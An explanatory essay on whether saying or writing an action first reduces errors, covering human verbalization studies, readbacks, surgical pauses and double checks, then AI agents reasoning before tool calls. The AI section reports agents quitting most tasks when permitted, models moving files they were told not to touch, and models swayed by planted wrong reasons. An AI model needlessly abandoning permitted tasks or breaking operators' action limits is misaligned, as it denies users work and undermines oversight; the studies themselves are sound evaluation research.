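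Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for a change in performance when people write down their strategy, because that is a Level 3 report. The theory has more difficulty explaining what Schooler and colleagues found when they asked students only to think aloud. In one comparison, the share of insight problems solved was 35 percentage points lower among students who talked than among silent students. The gap was under two points on problems that people can solve step by step. Schooler and colleagues argue that insight depends on memory processes that people cannot put into words, and that talking draws attention away from those processes.

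Some students received a hint that they might be stuck in the wrong approach and should try another. Among them, however, talkers did worse on both kinds of problem, by 22 points on insight problems and 29 on the others. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint made people search their memories for something they had missed, even when a problem needed only patient work. If so, whether talking does harm depends on both the problem and how a person approaches it.

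These comparisons used only three problems of each type. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, point out that at least two of the three insight problems were largely spatial, whereas the ordinary problems were mostly verbal. They gave 32 problems to 80 students, half of whom thought aloud. The insight problems and the ordinary problems each included eight spatial and eight verbal ones. The students who thought aloud did worse than the others on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but on only 3 of the 16 verbal ones. Whether a problem required insight made little difference, as they did worse on 9 of the 16 insight problems and 8 of the 16 ordinary ones.

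That makes spatial content a better explanation than insight, because having to talk may make people replace a useful mental picture with a less useful description. Some AI models also do worse on certain tasks when they reason in words. But the harm is probably modest, because only three of the 32 problems individually showed a statistically significant difference, and Fox and colleagues still found no effect of plain thinking aloud after accounting for whether tasks were mainly visual.

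Describing a face can make it harder to recognise. In a 1990 study by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a bank robbery and then either described the robber or did an unrelated writing task. Those who described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. This effect, called verbal overshadowing, occurs when putting something into words impairs a person's later use of what they could not put into words.

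Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, tested the finding on a much larger scale. Thirty-one laboratories showed people the original video. Half the participants spent five minutes describing the robber, and the other half listed countries and their capitals. Everyone then did a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the line-up. Those who had described the robber were only 4 percentage points less likely to identify him.

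The effect was small because the protocol had mistakenly swapped the original experiment's order of the crossword and the description. Twenty-two of the laboratories reran the study with the crossword first, so that people described the robber just before the line-up, and found a difference of 16 points. Verbal overshadowing is therefore real, but smaller than the original study suggested and very sensitive to timing. In the rerun, people also waited 20 minutes before describing the robber, so the comparison does not show whether that wait or the short gap before the line-up was responsible.

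An announcement comes just before the action, which was the worse timing in these experiments. But few announcements are as detailed as a five-minute description of a face. A pharmacist who says "I'm taking the blue box" has said little that could displace the memory of what the box looks like.

Giving reasons can also hurt when people judge by feel. Schooler and colleagues describe a study in which people tasted strawberry jams. Those who only rated the jams agreed quite well with the experts at *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products. Those who first wrote down reasons for their preferences showed little agreement with the experts. Their ratings closely followed the reasons they had written, so they seem to have judged the jams by whatever was easy to describe.

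Explaining is most likely to help when a task consists of deliberate steps, words can express what matters about each step, and people would otherwise act before planning. The Tower of Hanoi fits this description, even though it is partly spatial, because a move is easy to name and easy to make too soon. Talking is most likely to do harm when success depends on a face, a taste or a mental image. It also tends to help skilled people less and disrupt them more, since they already do much of the task without attending to the steps.

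### Are the reasons true?

A reason can improve someone's work without being the real cause of what they did. Nisbett and Wilson argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked to explain themselves, people rely on general beliefs about what would plausibly cause such behaviour. Their explanations are sometimes correct, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

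In their best-known example, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence their answers to later questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the chance of giving the target answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers in other ways, such as saying their mother used Tide.

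Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong in general. Ericsson and Simon add that people could not have answered many of the questions in this research from memory. Researchers often asked them well after the event, when the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. Sometimes they asked people why they had behaved differently from another group, whose behaviour they had never seen. It is unsurprising that people answered such questions by theorising.

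The two sides interpret the same experiment differently. In 1931 Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically soon thought of turning a cord into a pendulum. Fewer than a third later said that the hint had helped. Nisbett and Wilson doubt even those reports, because people who had first seen a useless hint credited that one. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who left it out remembered the solution coming all at once, and the hint may never have stayed in their short-term memory long enough to report.

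The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accept that people often cannot say what caused a choice if they never attended to the cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking study, similarly argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper may be able to describe comparing the stockings without knowing why the last pair seemed best.

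An announcement reports a plan, and people's statements of what they are about to do can be very accurate. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell (1963), people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The experiment repeated one by Verplanck and Oskamp, which had seemed to show that people's statements did not match their actions. In that earlier study, people sorted illustrated cards while stating the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded them for stating the right rule, they gave a correct or nearly equivalent one on 92.8% of trials but put the card in the right pile on only 76.8%. Dulany and O'Connell found that the pictures were ambiguous, and that people who knew the correct rule from the start misplaced just as many cards.

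Sorting cards is easy and the action follows at once, so this is weak evidence of how often a tired driver will call one thing and do another. Hearing the rule also wouldn't have helped a listener catch the misplaced cards, because the errors arose in applying the rule to a particular picture.

### Naming the next step or justifying it

Requiring people to name their next step during deliberate work should therefore slow them down slightly and leave the quality of their thinking about the same. Ray's study with switches suggests that it may sometimes improve their work by making them plan before they act. However, most of these studies measure how well people solve problems, and hardly any measure slips, so a near-zero effect of thinking aloud is compatible with the fall in wrong button presses when people call out what they see.

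Requiring people to give a reason is a larger intervention. It can make a novice plan, as in the Tower of Hanoi study, or make an expert rely on whatever is easiest to put into words, as in the jam study. Such a rule changes how people do the job, so whoever introduces it should test it like any other change in procedure.

The dispute over introspection matters less for a listener than one might expect, because a listener can check a stated reason against the facts. If a nurse says "I'm giving the higher dose because her kidneys are fine", a colleague who knows the latest blood test can object if they aren't, even though the colleague can't check whether that belief really led the nurse to the dose. A reason like "it seems best" gives the colleague nothing to check, even if the nurse means it.

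## Do colleagues catch more mistakes when actions are called out first?

The conductor who signalled a departure one minute early had not called out the time, so the driver noticed the mistake without hearing a call. *Pointing and Calling* does not explain how. The driver probably compared the signal with the scheduled time on the timetable, which Japanese drivers have in the cab and point at before leaving a station. The train would not move until the driver started it.

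A call might not have helped the driver much. If Nishiue had read out the correct time and still signalled a minute early, the driver would have needed a clock to notice, just as without the call. The call would have given the driver something new to check only if Nishiue had misread the timetable. Colleagues can evidently catch some errors that nobody announces.

### Repeating an instruction back

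Most measurements concern readbacks, in which the person about to act repeats the instruction to the person who gave it. If a controller assigns 3,000 feet and the pilot answers "descending to 2,000", the pilot has announced a wrong action to someone who can recognize the mistake.

*Prevent Communication Error By Talk-Back and Confirmation-Talk* (Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues, 2019), a railway study, tested two methods experimentally. In talk-back the listener repeats the message, and in confirmation-talk the two people confirm what it means. Each method cut the rate of communication errors by about half. The abstract does not describe the task or the participants, and it gives no error rates, so "half" could mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. The same team had already singled out both methods in *Learning Method of Communication Error Prevention* (2018), after analysing accident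 reports and railway workers' experience of misunderstandings.

One weakness of repeating a message is that people can repeat a word without knowing what it means. Takayasu, Shimazaki and Ishida (2017), in *Communication errors of railroad company employees caused by the mutual operation service*, studied companies that run trains on one another's lines and sometimes use different terms for the same thing. In simulations, employees gave more correct answers after a confirming conversation than after plain repetition. The advantage is probably smaller among people who share a vocabulary.

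Aviation has more detailed data, because air traffic control records its radio traffic. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers 48 hours of tape from eight American facilities that guide aircraft to and from airports. Controllers gave 9,409 instructions, and pilots made 81 errors in reading them back, a rate of just under 1%. The controllers caught 49 of the 81 errors.

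| What the pilot got wrong | Readback errors | Caught by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Radio frequency | 21 | 16 (76%) |
| Speed | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Heading | 29 | 13 (45%) |
| Other | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| All | 81 | 49 (60%) |

If nobody would have noticed any of these errors without the readback, readbacks reduced uncorrected misunderstandings from 0.86% of instructions to 0.34%. This probably overstates the benefit, because controllers also watch where aircraft go, and some pilots may have understood the instruction but misspoken. But some misunderstandings can't be heard on the tapes. Pilots repeated the whole instruction only 60% of the time, and a controller can't hear an error in a part the pilot leaves out.

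Controllers missed 40% of the errors, even though they had given the instructions themselves a few seconds earlier. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers caught more errors in altitudes and frequencies than in headings because they routinely assign the same altitudes and frequencies. Headings vary more. One controller told a pilot to fly a heading of 310 and slow to 210, and the pilot read back a speed of 310 and a heading of 210. The controller missed the error, perhaps because both numbers sounded familiar.

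Other studies give very different figures. According to *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), controllers handling aircraft en route can catch up to 90% of readback errors. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of approach control in which 6% of readbacks were wrong and 92% of those errors went uncorrected. In the model from the first section, the share of visible errors that the listener notices would then range from 0.08 to 0.9.

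Part of this spread probably comes from differences in what researchers count as an error. Chen and colleagues studied 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at John F. Kennedy airport in New York, and found that pilots often reordered or shortened instructions. In one exchange the pilot left out a right turn, and the controller did not object, perhaps because right was the only sensible way to go. Anyone who counts every such difference as an error will find many errors and few corrections.

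Missed readback errors rarely lead to anything serious. Chen and colleagues estimate that American airport towers have about one runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission, for every 163,000 readback errors that controllers miss. The estimate relies on round numbers, such as one error per hour on each radio frequency, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. Still, it implies that a good safety record is weak evidence that controllers are listening carefully to readbacks.

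### Callouts in the cockpit

A pilot can read back an instruction correctly and still carry it out wrongly. On one of the tapes that Cardosi and colleagues studied, a pilot repeated a radio frequency correctly, dialled a different one, and had to call back to ask for the correct one again. A controller could not have caught this slip from the pilot's words, but a second pilot watching the dial could have.

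The *ATC Communication Handbook* (2025) from Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau (JCAB) includes a procedure for such cases. The pilot who is flying says aloud what they are doing as they set the controls. The other pilot compares those words with what the first pilot's hands are doing and says what they see. Both then make a status call by reading out the instrument that displays the result. JCAB gives no figures on how many errors these callouts catch. The case for them rests on past incidents and the plausible idea that they reduce slips.

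One of JCAB's cases, based on real incidents, shows how an announcement can fail to prevent an error even when two people hear it. The control tower told a crew that had just landed to stop before a parallel runway, because another aircraft was about to land on it. The crew had been worrying about a flock of birds, and the pilot on the radio replied that they would cross the runway and that the birds had flown away. Neither the other pilot nor the controller corrected the reply, and the aircraft entered the runway. The controller then had to tell the approaching crew to abandon their landing.

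The pilot explicitly named the forbidden action to two people who had heard or given the instruction, but neither caught the error. The same message included news about the birds, which may have distracted them from it.

JCAB reports that pilots read instructions back nearly 100% of the time, but controllers often fail to check the readbacks properly, mainly because they are busy and dividing their attention. An airline that measured only how often its pilots read instructions back would therefore overestimate how well the procedure was working.

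### A pause before an irreversible cut

Surgeons can pause to check before a step they cannot undo. Mascagni, Rodríguez-Luna and colleagues (2021), in *Intraoperative time out to promote the implementation of the critical view*, studied such a pause in keyhole operations to remove the gallbladder. The surgeon must clip and cut the cystic duct, a small tube that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct. The worst errors happen when surgeons mistake the main duct for the small one. Mascagni and colleagues cite an estimate that visual illusions of this kind cause 97% of major bile duct injuries.

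These errors are mistakes rather than slips, so "I'm cutting the cystic duct" would sound correct to anyone who could not see the duct. Surgeons therefore look for the "critical view of safety" before they cut. They separate the lowest part of the gallbladder from the surface behind it and clear away enough tissue to see that only two structures, the duct and an artery, enter it.

In December 2018, two of the researchers spoke at a staff meeting at a hospital in Strasbourg. They asked surgeons to pause for five seconds before clipping or cutting, and to point to the features of the safe view and name them to their assistant. The pointing and naming drew on research into pointing and calling, including *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes*. Two reviewers then judged videos of 343 operations by 17 surgeons, about half from the year before the talk and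 half from the year after.

| Measure | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon achieved the full safe view | 25 of 157 (15.9%) | 64 of 145 (44.1%) |
| Surgeon abandoned the standard operation | 14 of 171 (8.2%) | 27 of 172 (15.7%) |
| Median time before the first clip | 17 min 26 s | 23 min 12 s |
| Patients with complications | 2 | 4 |
| Major bile duct injuries | 0 | 0 |

The first row measures compliance with a safety step and leaves out the abandoned operations. Compliance nearly tripled, which is impressive for a short talk at a meeting. Senior residents, who are still in training, improved most, from 7% to 39%. Surgeons also became more willing to switch to another method. This may reflect good judgement or harder cases, since more patients in the second year had a history of gallbladder inflammation.

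The study has no findings on the error that the pause should prevent, which is in the last row. Mascagni and colleagues put the usual rate of bile duct injuries at 0.3% to 1.5%, so 343 operations would produce about one to five. Showing reliably that the pause had halved a rate of 1% would take more than 4,000 operations with the pause and as many without it.

Nobody observed whether the surgeons paused or spoke. The talk may have worked by reminding them what the safe view looks like. They also took longer to place the first clip, which suggests they prepared the area more carefully well before any pause. Any who did pause may have noticed a problem themselves, or the assistant may have pointed it out. The effect also faded. In the videos, surgeons achieved the safe view in nearly 70% of operations soon after the talk but in only about 45% a year later, possibly because fewer were still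 pausing.

The starting rate was also low outside Strasbourg. In 160 videos analysed in *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, surgeons achieved the safe view in 18% of operations on patients without inflammation and 10% on patients with it. A reminder may help less where people already follow the procedure.

Surgical teams also commonly pause before the first incision, but a study of that pause can easily measure something other than errors. *The surgical time-out* (2025) observed 60 cardiac teams and recorded how long the pause lasted and how often a nurse left the room to fetch instruments.

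### Does the listener still check independently?

Hearing a colleague's conclusion can make a listener less likely to reach a different one. A nurse who hears "this is the 5-milligram vial" may read the label only to confirm what was said. Researchers call this a primed check. In an independent check, the second person looks without knowing what the first person found.

Masuda and colleagues at the Railway Technical Research Institute tested how much this matters in *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error* (2018). Students looked for four Japanese characters on 12 screens of 160 characters each. Six of the screens contained 12 targets among similar-looking characters. Some students checked the screens once. In the other groups, either the same student or a second one checked them again, with the marks from the first check either still visible in red or removed.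 A target counted as missed only if both checks missed it.

Students missed fewer targets with any of the four kinds of double check than with a single check. Overall, they missed fewer when the earlier marks were hidden. Two people did better than one person checking twice when the marks were visible, but there was no significant difference when the marks were hidden. One person who rechecks without seeing the earlier marks may therefore be nearly as useful as a colleague.

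The result is less clear when one person hears another's conclusion, which is the situation that matters most here. Hiding the marks made a statistically clear difference only when the same student checked twice. It is also uncertain why visible marks did harm. Students may have made less effort because the work looked finished, and they did complete the second check faster. Or the red marks may have drawn their eyes away from unmarked targets, which a spoken call would not do in the same way.

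Adding people can even make checking worse. Masuda and colleagues describe an experiment by Shimakura and Tanaka (2003) in which people checked printed addresses on envelopes. Groups of three or more caught fewer errors than groups of two. When people sorted bottles and each checked a different thing, such as the number, the label or the size, larger groups caught more errors. Psychologists call the tendency to make less effort in a group social loafing. These results suggest giving the listener a separate job, such as comparing the call with the patient's chart, rather than asking them to repeat the speaker's check.

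Hospitals have tried double checks on a large scale, usually by requiring two nurses to check certain medicines. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found that nurses carried out between 52% and 97% of required double checks, but it did not find enough evidence that double checks reduce errors. None of the studies measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether the checks were independent or primed. This second gap is serious because, as *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes, a record of a completed double check does not show that the second nurse checked independently.

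Randomised simulations measure detection more directly, but their results are mixed. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) found that nurses identified more errors when two of them checked. A trial published in 2026, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection*, compared single checks with independent double checks in 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* uses the 2026 trial to argue that double-checking fails because of social loafing. On that view, checking separately is not enough, because each nurse still knows that someone else is checking too.

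One hospital stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a hospital that checks less may also discover fewer of its errors.

JCAB's procedure for two-pilot crews keeps the announcement but has both pilots interpret each instruction independently before either says what it means. The flying pilot then gives a thumbs-up or says "Roger", which doesn't reveal their interpretation. After that, the other pilot reads the instruction back, and the flying pilot compares the readback with what they had already understood. If either is unsure, they ask the controller to repeat the instruction instead of discussing it with each other. JCAB expects this to reduce errors significantly but has not published a test. A hospital could do something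 similar by having the second nurse work out a dose before hearing the first nurse's figure.

### What a listener needs

To catch a mistake, a listener has to know the right answer before hearing the call, from a source that the speaker's error has not affected. The driver had a timetable, and a controller knows which instruction they gave. A surgeon's assistant is less able to catch mistakes in keyhole surgery, because both of them look at the same video image and may be misled by the same illusion. JCAB similarly says that if both pilots have misunderstood an instruction, only the controller can catch the error.

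The listener also needs time to object. The driver had time after the conductor's signal because nothing happened until the driver acted. Pilots make their callouts while setting the controls, which leaves almost no time, so the second pilot will often be correcting an error that has already happened. That is acceptable for a radio frequency, which the crew can change back, but a callout that late is useless for a bile duct, so the surgeons were asked to speak before placing the first clip.

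Even a listener who knows the answer and has time may keep quiet. JCAB warns that junior crew members may hesitate to correct a senior colleague, and asks senior members to make it easy for juniors to speak up. It adds that too little difference in authority can also cause trouble by leaving it unclear who decides. Masuda and colleagues tested only pairs of students who had never met, and expect that too much trust in a partner could make people check less carefully.

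A rule about how to object helps only if the listener is paying attention. In JCAB's procedure, the flying pilot says "Confirm" or "Say again" if the readback sounds wrong, and silence is taken to mean the readback was correct. But the pilot may also be silent because they were distracted and missed an error.

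## Does writing down its intention first make an AI agent more accurate?

AI agents usually complete more tasks when they write something before each action, even if nobody reads it. But most experiments test whole paragraphs of reasoning, not one-sentence announcements. In the closest test of a single line, the improvement was large, though the models were small and older and made one tool call per task.

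### How a sentence can change a command

An announcement can change the command that follows because a language model computes each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, including what it has just written.

In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) tested how an agent's thoughts affect its next action. The agent had to heat an apple in a simulated kitchen and throw it away. Just after it opened the microwave, they inserted different thoughts and recorded how likely each next action became. Without a thought, the model favoured heating the apple but gave some probability to other actions. A relevant thought strengthened its preference for suitable actions, while false or conflicting thoughts made unsuitable ones more likely.

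Across 134 household tasks, writing a thought lowered the model's average uncertainty about its next action, measured as entropy, from 1.23 to 0.30. In natural logarithms, that is roughly like going from an even choice among three or four actions to near certainty about one.

A model can also become more certain of a wrong action. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a test with 400 pairs of household actions, in which researchers inserted a plausible but incorrect reason for choosing the worse action. The original model followed the bad reason 81.75% of the time, compared with 28.25% for a specially trained version. Sato's driver, who called out the wrong section of track and then sped up too early, may have made a similar error.

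### From ReAct to built-in reasoning

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) made the first direct comparison. It gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a few worked examples of each task, either with or without thoughts between the actions. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best of six prompts with thoughts succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the best prompt without them. Choosing the best prompt inflates both figures, and the average across the six prompts with thoughts was 57%. In a simulated online shop, the model bought a suitable product 40.0% of the time with thoughts and 30.1% without.

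Many of these thoughts split a goal into steps, tracked progress or recalled where people usually keep an object, rather than announcing an action. Yao and colleagues also tried thoughts that only described the surroundings and what remained to be done, which resemble status calls. With those thoughts, the best success rate on ALFWorld was 53%, compared with 71% for freer thoughts.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes success on ALFWorld mainly to how closely the examples resembled the task, rather than to the thoughts. But Yao and colleagues used the same examples with and without thoughts, so similarity alone does not easily explain why the results differed.

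Kim and colleagues found a smaller gain with a newer model. GPT-4o succeeded on 76.1% of ALFWorld tasks without thoughts, 85.1% when it thought about its next action each time, and 93.3% when it instead considered how its current situation related to the goal. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, scored 21.6%, 29.1% and 60.5% in the same three conditions. Merely stating the situation or the goal was less effective than thinking about the next action.

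Planning once at the start worked about as well for GPT-4o as thinking at every step. The smaller model gained little from a plan in a set of simulated science experiments, succeeding on 14.2% of tasks without any thoughts, 14.7% with a plan at the start, and 27.5% with a thought before each action. Kim and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble retaining and following their plans.

In March 2025 Anthropic described giving its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool called "think", which let it stop and write in the middle of a task. The tool only adds a thought to a log, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The "think" tool*. In a simulated customer-service test, the success rate on airline requests rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when the prompt also gave examples of how to think about them. On retail requests, which had simpler rules, it rose from 78.3% to 81.2% without examples.

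The examples may account for much of the airline result, because the tool without them helped less. Anthropic found no improvement on tasks that needed only one tool call or several independent calls.

Anthropic now recommends Claude's built-in reasoning over the "think" tool in most cases. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to start with a medium level of reasoning, or a low level if they had previously turned it off or nearly off. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had recommended starting with a brief rationale and giving status updates before tool calls in GPT-5's minimal-reasoning mode.

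Agents built on current models usually reason before acting, whether or not anyone asks them to announce their actions. By the time such an agent writes "I will delete the test database", it may already have chosen the database, so writing the sentence is less likely to change that choice.

### Knowing which tool to use, and using it

Built-in reasoning can help an agent act on what it already knows. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models which tools they would need for a task and, separately, let them attempt it. Of the tasks, 310 required an external tool, such as one that looks up live data.

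The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B identified the right tools but failed to use them correctly in 43.87% of these tasks. It used the right tools correctly after failing to identify them in 1.29%, a gap of 42.58 percentage points. In the reasoning version, the gap was only 1.96 points. The ordinary version's errors resemble human slips and lapses more than mistakes, since the model could identify what it needed to do but did not do it.

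The improvement was smaller in model families whose gap was already smaller without reasoning. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap fell from 10.00 to 3.87 points, and Qwen3.5's from 6.78 to 4.51. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 44.51 points, so reasoning does not guarantee that a model's actions will reflect its knowledge.

Reasoning did not stop models from using tools unnecessarily either. On tasks that required no tool, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it needed none but called one anyway 42% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary version. The reasoning version's rate was higher partly because it recognised more often that it needed no tool.

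Li and colleagues found a gap that an announcement might help close, but they didn't test whether it would, because they did not ask the models to name a tool immediately before calling it. The ordinary and reasoning versions may also differ in training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the written reasoning.

### Computation, content or a chance to reconsider

Writing down its intention first could help an agent in three ways. It gives the agent more computation before it acts, the text may contain a useful conclusion, and the pause may let the agent drop a bad action.

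*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested the first two explanations with a small file system. The agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive and leave locked files alone. It occasionally received a message that a file's lock status had changed. The message didn't include the new status, so the agent had to work out from earlier messages whether the file was now locked.

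The experiment used 400 saved situations for each of two models and changed only the text immediately before the command. The table shows how often an attempt to move or delete a file broke the rule against touching locked files.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| As many dots as the model's reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| The model's reasoning from a different episode | 82% | 40% |
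| A correct list of each file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning for this situation | 6% | 4% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 to 128 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is too large to plausibly be chance. The dots hardly helped, so just having more tokens before the command does not explain the advantage.

This doesn't rule out every benefit of extra computation. A model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step, which a fixed row of dots doesn't allow. The words may help partly because they allow a longer calculation, and Mouseli and Moayedi do not claim to have kept the amount of computation equal.

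The results with the correct list give reason for caution about status calls. Even with the list, the models often tried to move files listed as locked. Qwen3-8B also acted more and checked less, inspecting files 18 times instead of 155. As a result, violations per situation did not fall in either model, although a smaller share of attempts broke the rule.

In a related experiment, researchers kept different kinds of notes from earlier turns and had the models act without fresh reasoning. With no notes, Qwen3.5-9B broke the rule 9.75 times per 100 decisions. Notes that only mentioned whether files were locked reduced this to 6.00, little better than the 6.50 from repeating the word "Noted". Notes that mentioned both a lock and an action, such as checking or moving a file, reduced it to 2.00. For Qwen3-8B, the difference between these two kinds of notes was too small to be clear. The researchers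 added this last comparison after seeing their first results, so it needs repeating.

They then gave the models reasoning written for a nearly identical history in which one file's lock status was different. Across 114 cases, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but it moved the file in 43 when given reasoning written for the version in which the file was unlocked. The model clearly used the content of the reasoning, even when it contradicted the history in the prompt.

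Other experiments suggest that the content of the reasoning has a smaller effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that, for a model that decides whether to intervene, replacing its reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions than removing it, so filler can evidently disrupt a model. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the originals than filler did, which suggests that the content had a modest effect. In *Agentic Critical Training*, removing the reasoning lowered the specially trained model's accuracy only from 86.50% to 80.75%.

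Where the reasoning appears may also matter. *PRIOR* (2026) studies examples used to train models to call tools, and concludes that the average amount of reasoning just before each call matters more than the total. An example can contain a lot of reasoning overall but little before any particular call. Because this evidence is about training, it does not show that having an already trained model write an extra sentence before a call would help.

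A test of the third explanation, the chance to reconsider, must have every agent write before acting but tell only some that they may stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, using 12 models and 144 simulated scenarios, many involving money, health records or home security. The requests were harmless but left out important details. In one scenario, a user wanted to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and an agent that did not ask for clarification could let in the wrong person.

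All the agents used ReAct prompts, so they wrote a thought before each action. Telling them they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, with almost no change in helpfulness. A stronger instruction listed situations in which they must quit, such as when they could not rule out harmful consequences. It raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

The results varied widely between models. On average, the six proprietary models gained 0.64 points in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open-weight ones gained only about 0.15 in safety. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 because it quit 72% of the tasks, and its helpfulness barely changed. GPT-4o also became much safer, but its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85.

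The agent could abandon almost three quarters of its tasks without becoming less helpful, so it was not helping much before. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, and the same instruction would probably reduce helpfulness more in routine work. An AI model also simulated the tools and scored the results, which makes the exact figures less certain.

Still, the experiment shows that writing a thought before each action does not by itself make an agent reconsider. The agents became safer when they had permission to quit, and safer still when they also had instructions on when to quit. Those instructions also included a direction to be careful, so that version tested more than the option to quit.

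### When writing first does harm

Reasoning in words can make AI models less accurate. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) tested models on tasks that people can do worse when they deliberate, including recognising a face after describing it in words (verbal overshadowing). The models also did worse on some of these tasks when they reasoned in words.

Later tests found that writing a thought before acting can lower success on ordinary agent tasks. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that wrote a ReAct thought with agents that only acted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 also had built-in reasoning in both conditions. Each cell gives the success rate with the written thought, then without it.

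| Model | Household tasks | Online shopping | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6% / 76.4% | 70.9% / 78.2% | 27.3% / 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% / 83.6% | 70.9% / 87.3% | 30.9% / 32.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.1% / 94.5% | 76.4% / 89.1% | 30.9% / 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6% / 80.0% | 78.2% / 70.9% | 43.6% / 40.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better without the written thought on all three kinds of task, as one would expect if the thought duplicated or interfered with the model's built-in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 did worse without it on all three, but only by two to four of the 55 tasks of each kind, which could easily be chance. The shopping results are more striking, because three of the four models did better without written thoughts, which had helped on this kind of task in 2022.

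Zhou and colleagues also noticed that reasoning models sometimes predicted the results of their actions and planned further steps, instead of acting and observing what happened. An announcement based on a predicted result could be clear but wrong.

Kim and colleagues found some household tasks on which only the agent that wrote thoughts failed. One agent searching for a bar of soap had already looked in a cabinet and found only a soap bottle. It then wrote a thought that ignored this, tried to return to the same cabinet and got stuck in a loop. When the agent instead considered its situation in relation to the goal, it went elsewhere and succeeded.

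A correct statement can also go out of date. In some of Mouseli and Moayedi's cases, a file was correctly noted as unlocked and then became locked. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with the earlier notes, but in only 10 without them. With both fresh reasoning and the notes, it still moved the file in 21. An agent that announces a deletion and then waits for approval could have the same problem, so it may need to check again before acting.

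### One line before the tool call

*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a one-line announcement. In each of 200 tasks, a model received a request and two to four functions, only one of which was right. The model had to choose a function and supply its arguments, which specify what the function acts on.

In one condition, the model first filled in a short template with the function's name and main arguments, using at most 30 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B then made the correct call 83.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% when it answered immediately. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved from 44.0% to 64.0%. The template did no better than 16 tokens of free reasoning, which gave 84.5% for the larger model and 71.5% for the smaller one.

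The call has to name the function anyway, so it is unclear why naming it one line earlier should help so much. Preventing invented function names does not explain the gain, since a method that forced the larger model to choose a valid name reached only 63.5%. The prompts also differed in wording, and telling a model to respond immediately may have made it do worse.

With up to 32 tokens of free-form reasoning, the smaller model chose the wrong function from those available in 1.5% of tasks, down from 30.5% without reasoning. But when it chose the right function, it still got the arguments wrong 33% of the time, compared with 31% without reasoning. An agent that deletes the production database instead of the test one makes this second kind of error, because it uses the right command on the wrong target.

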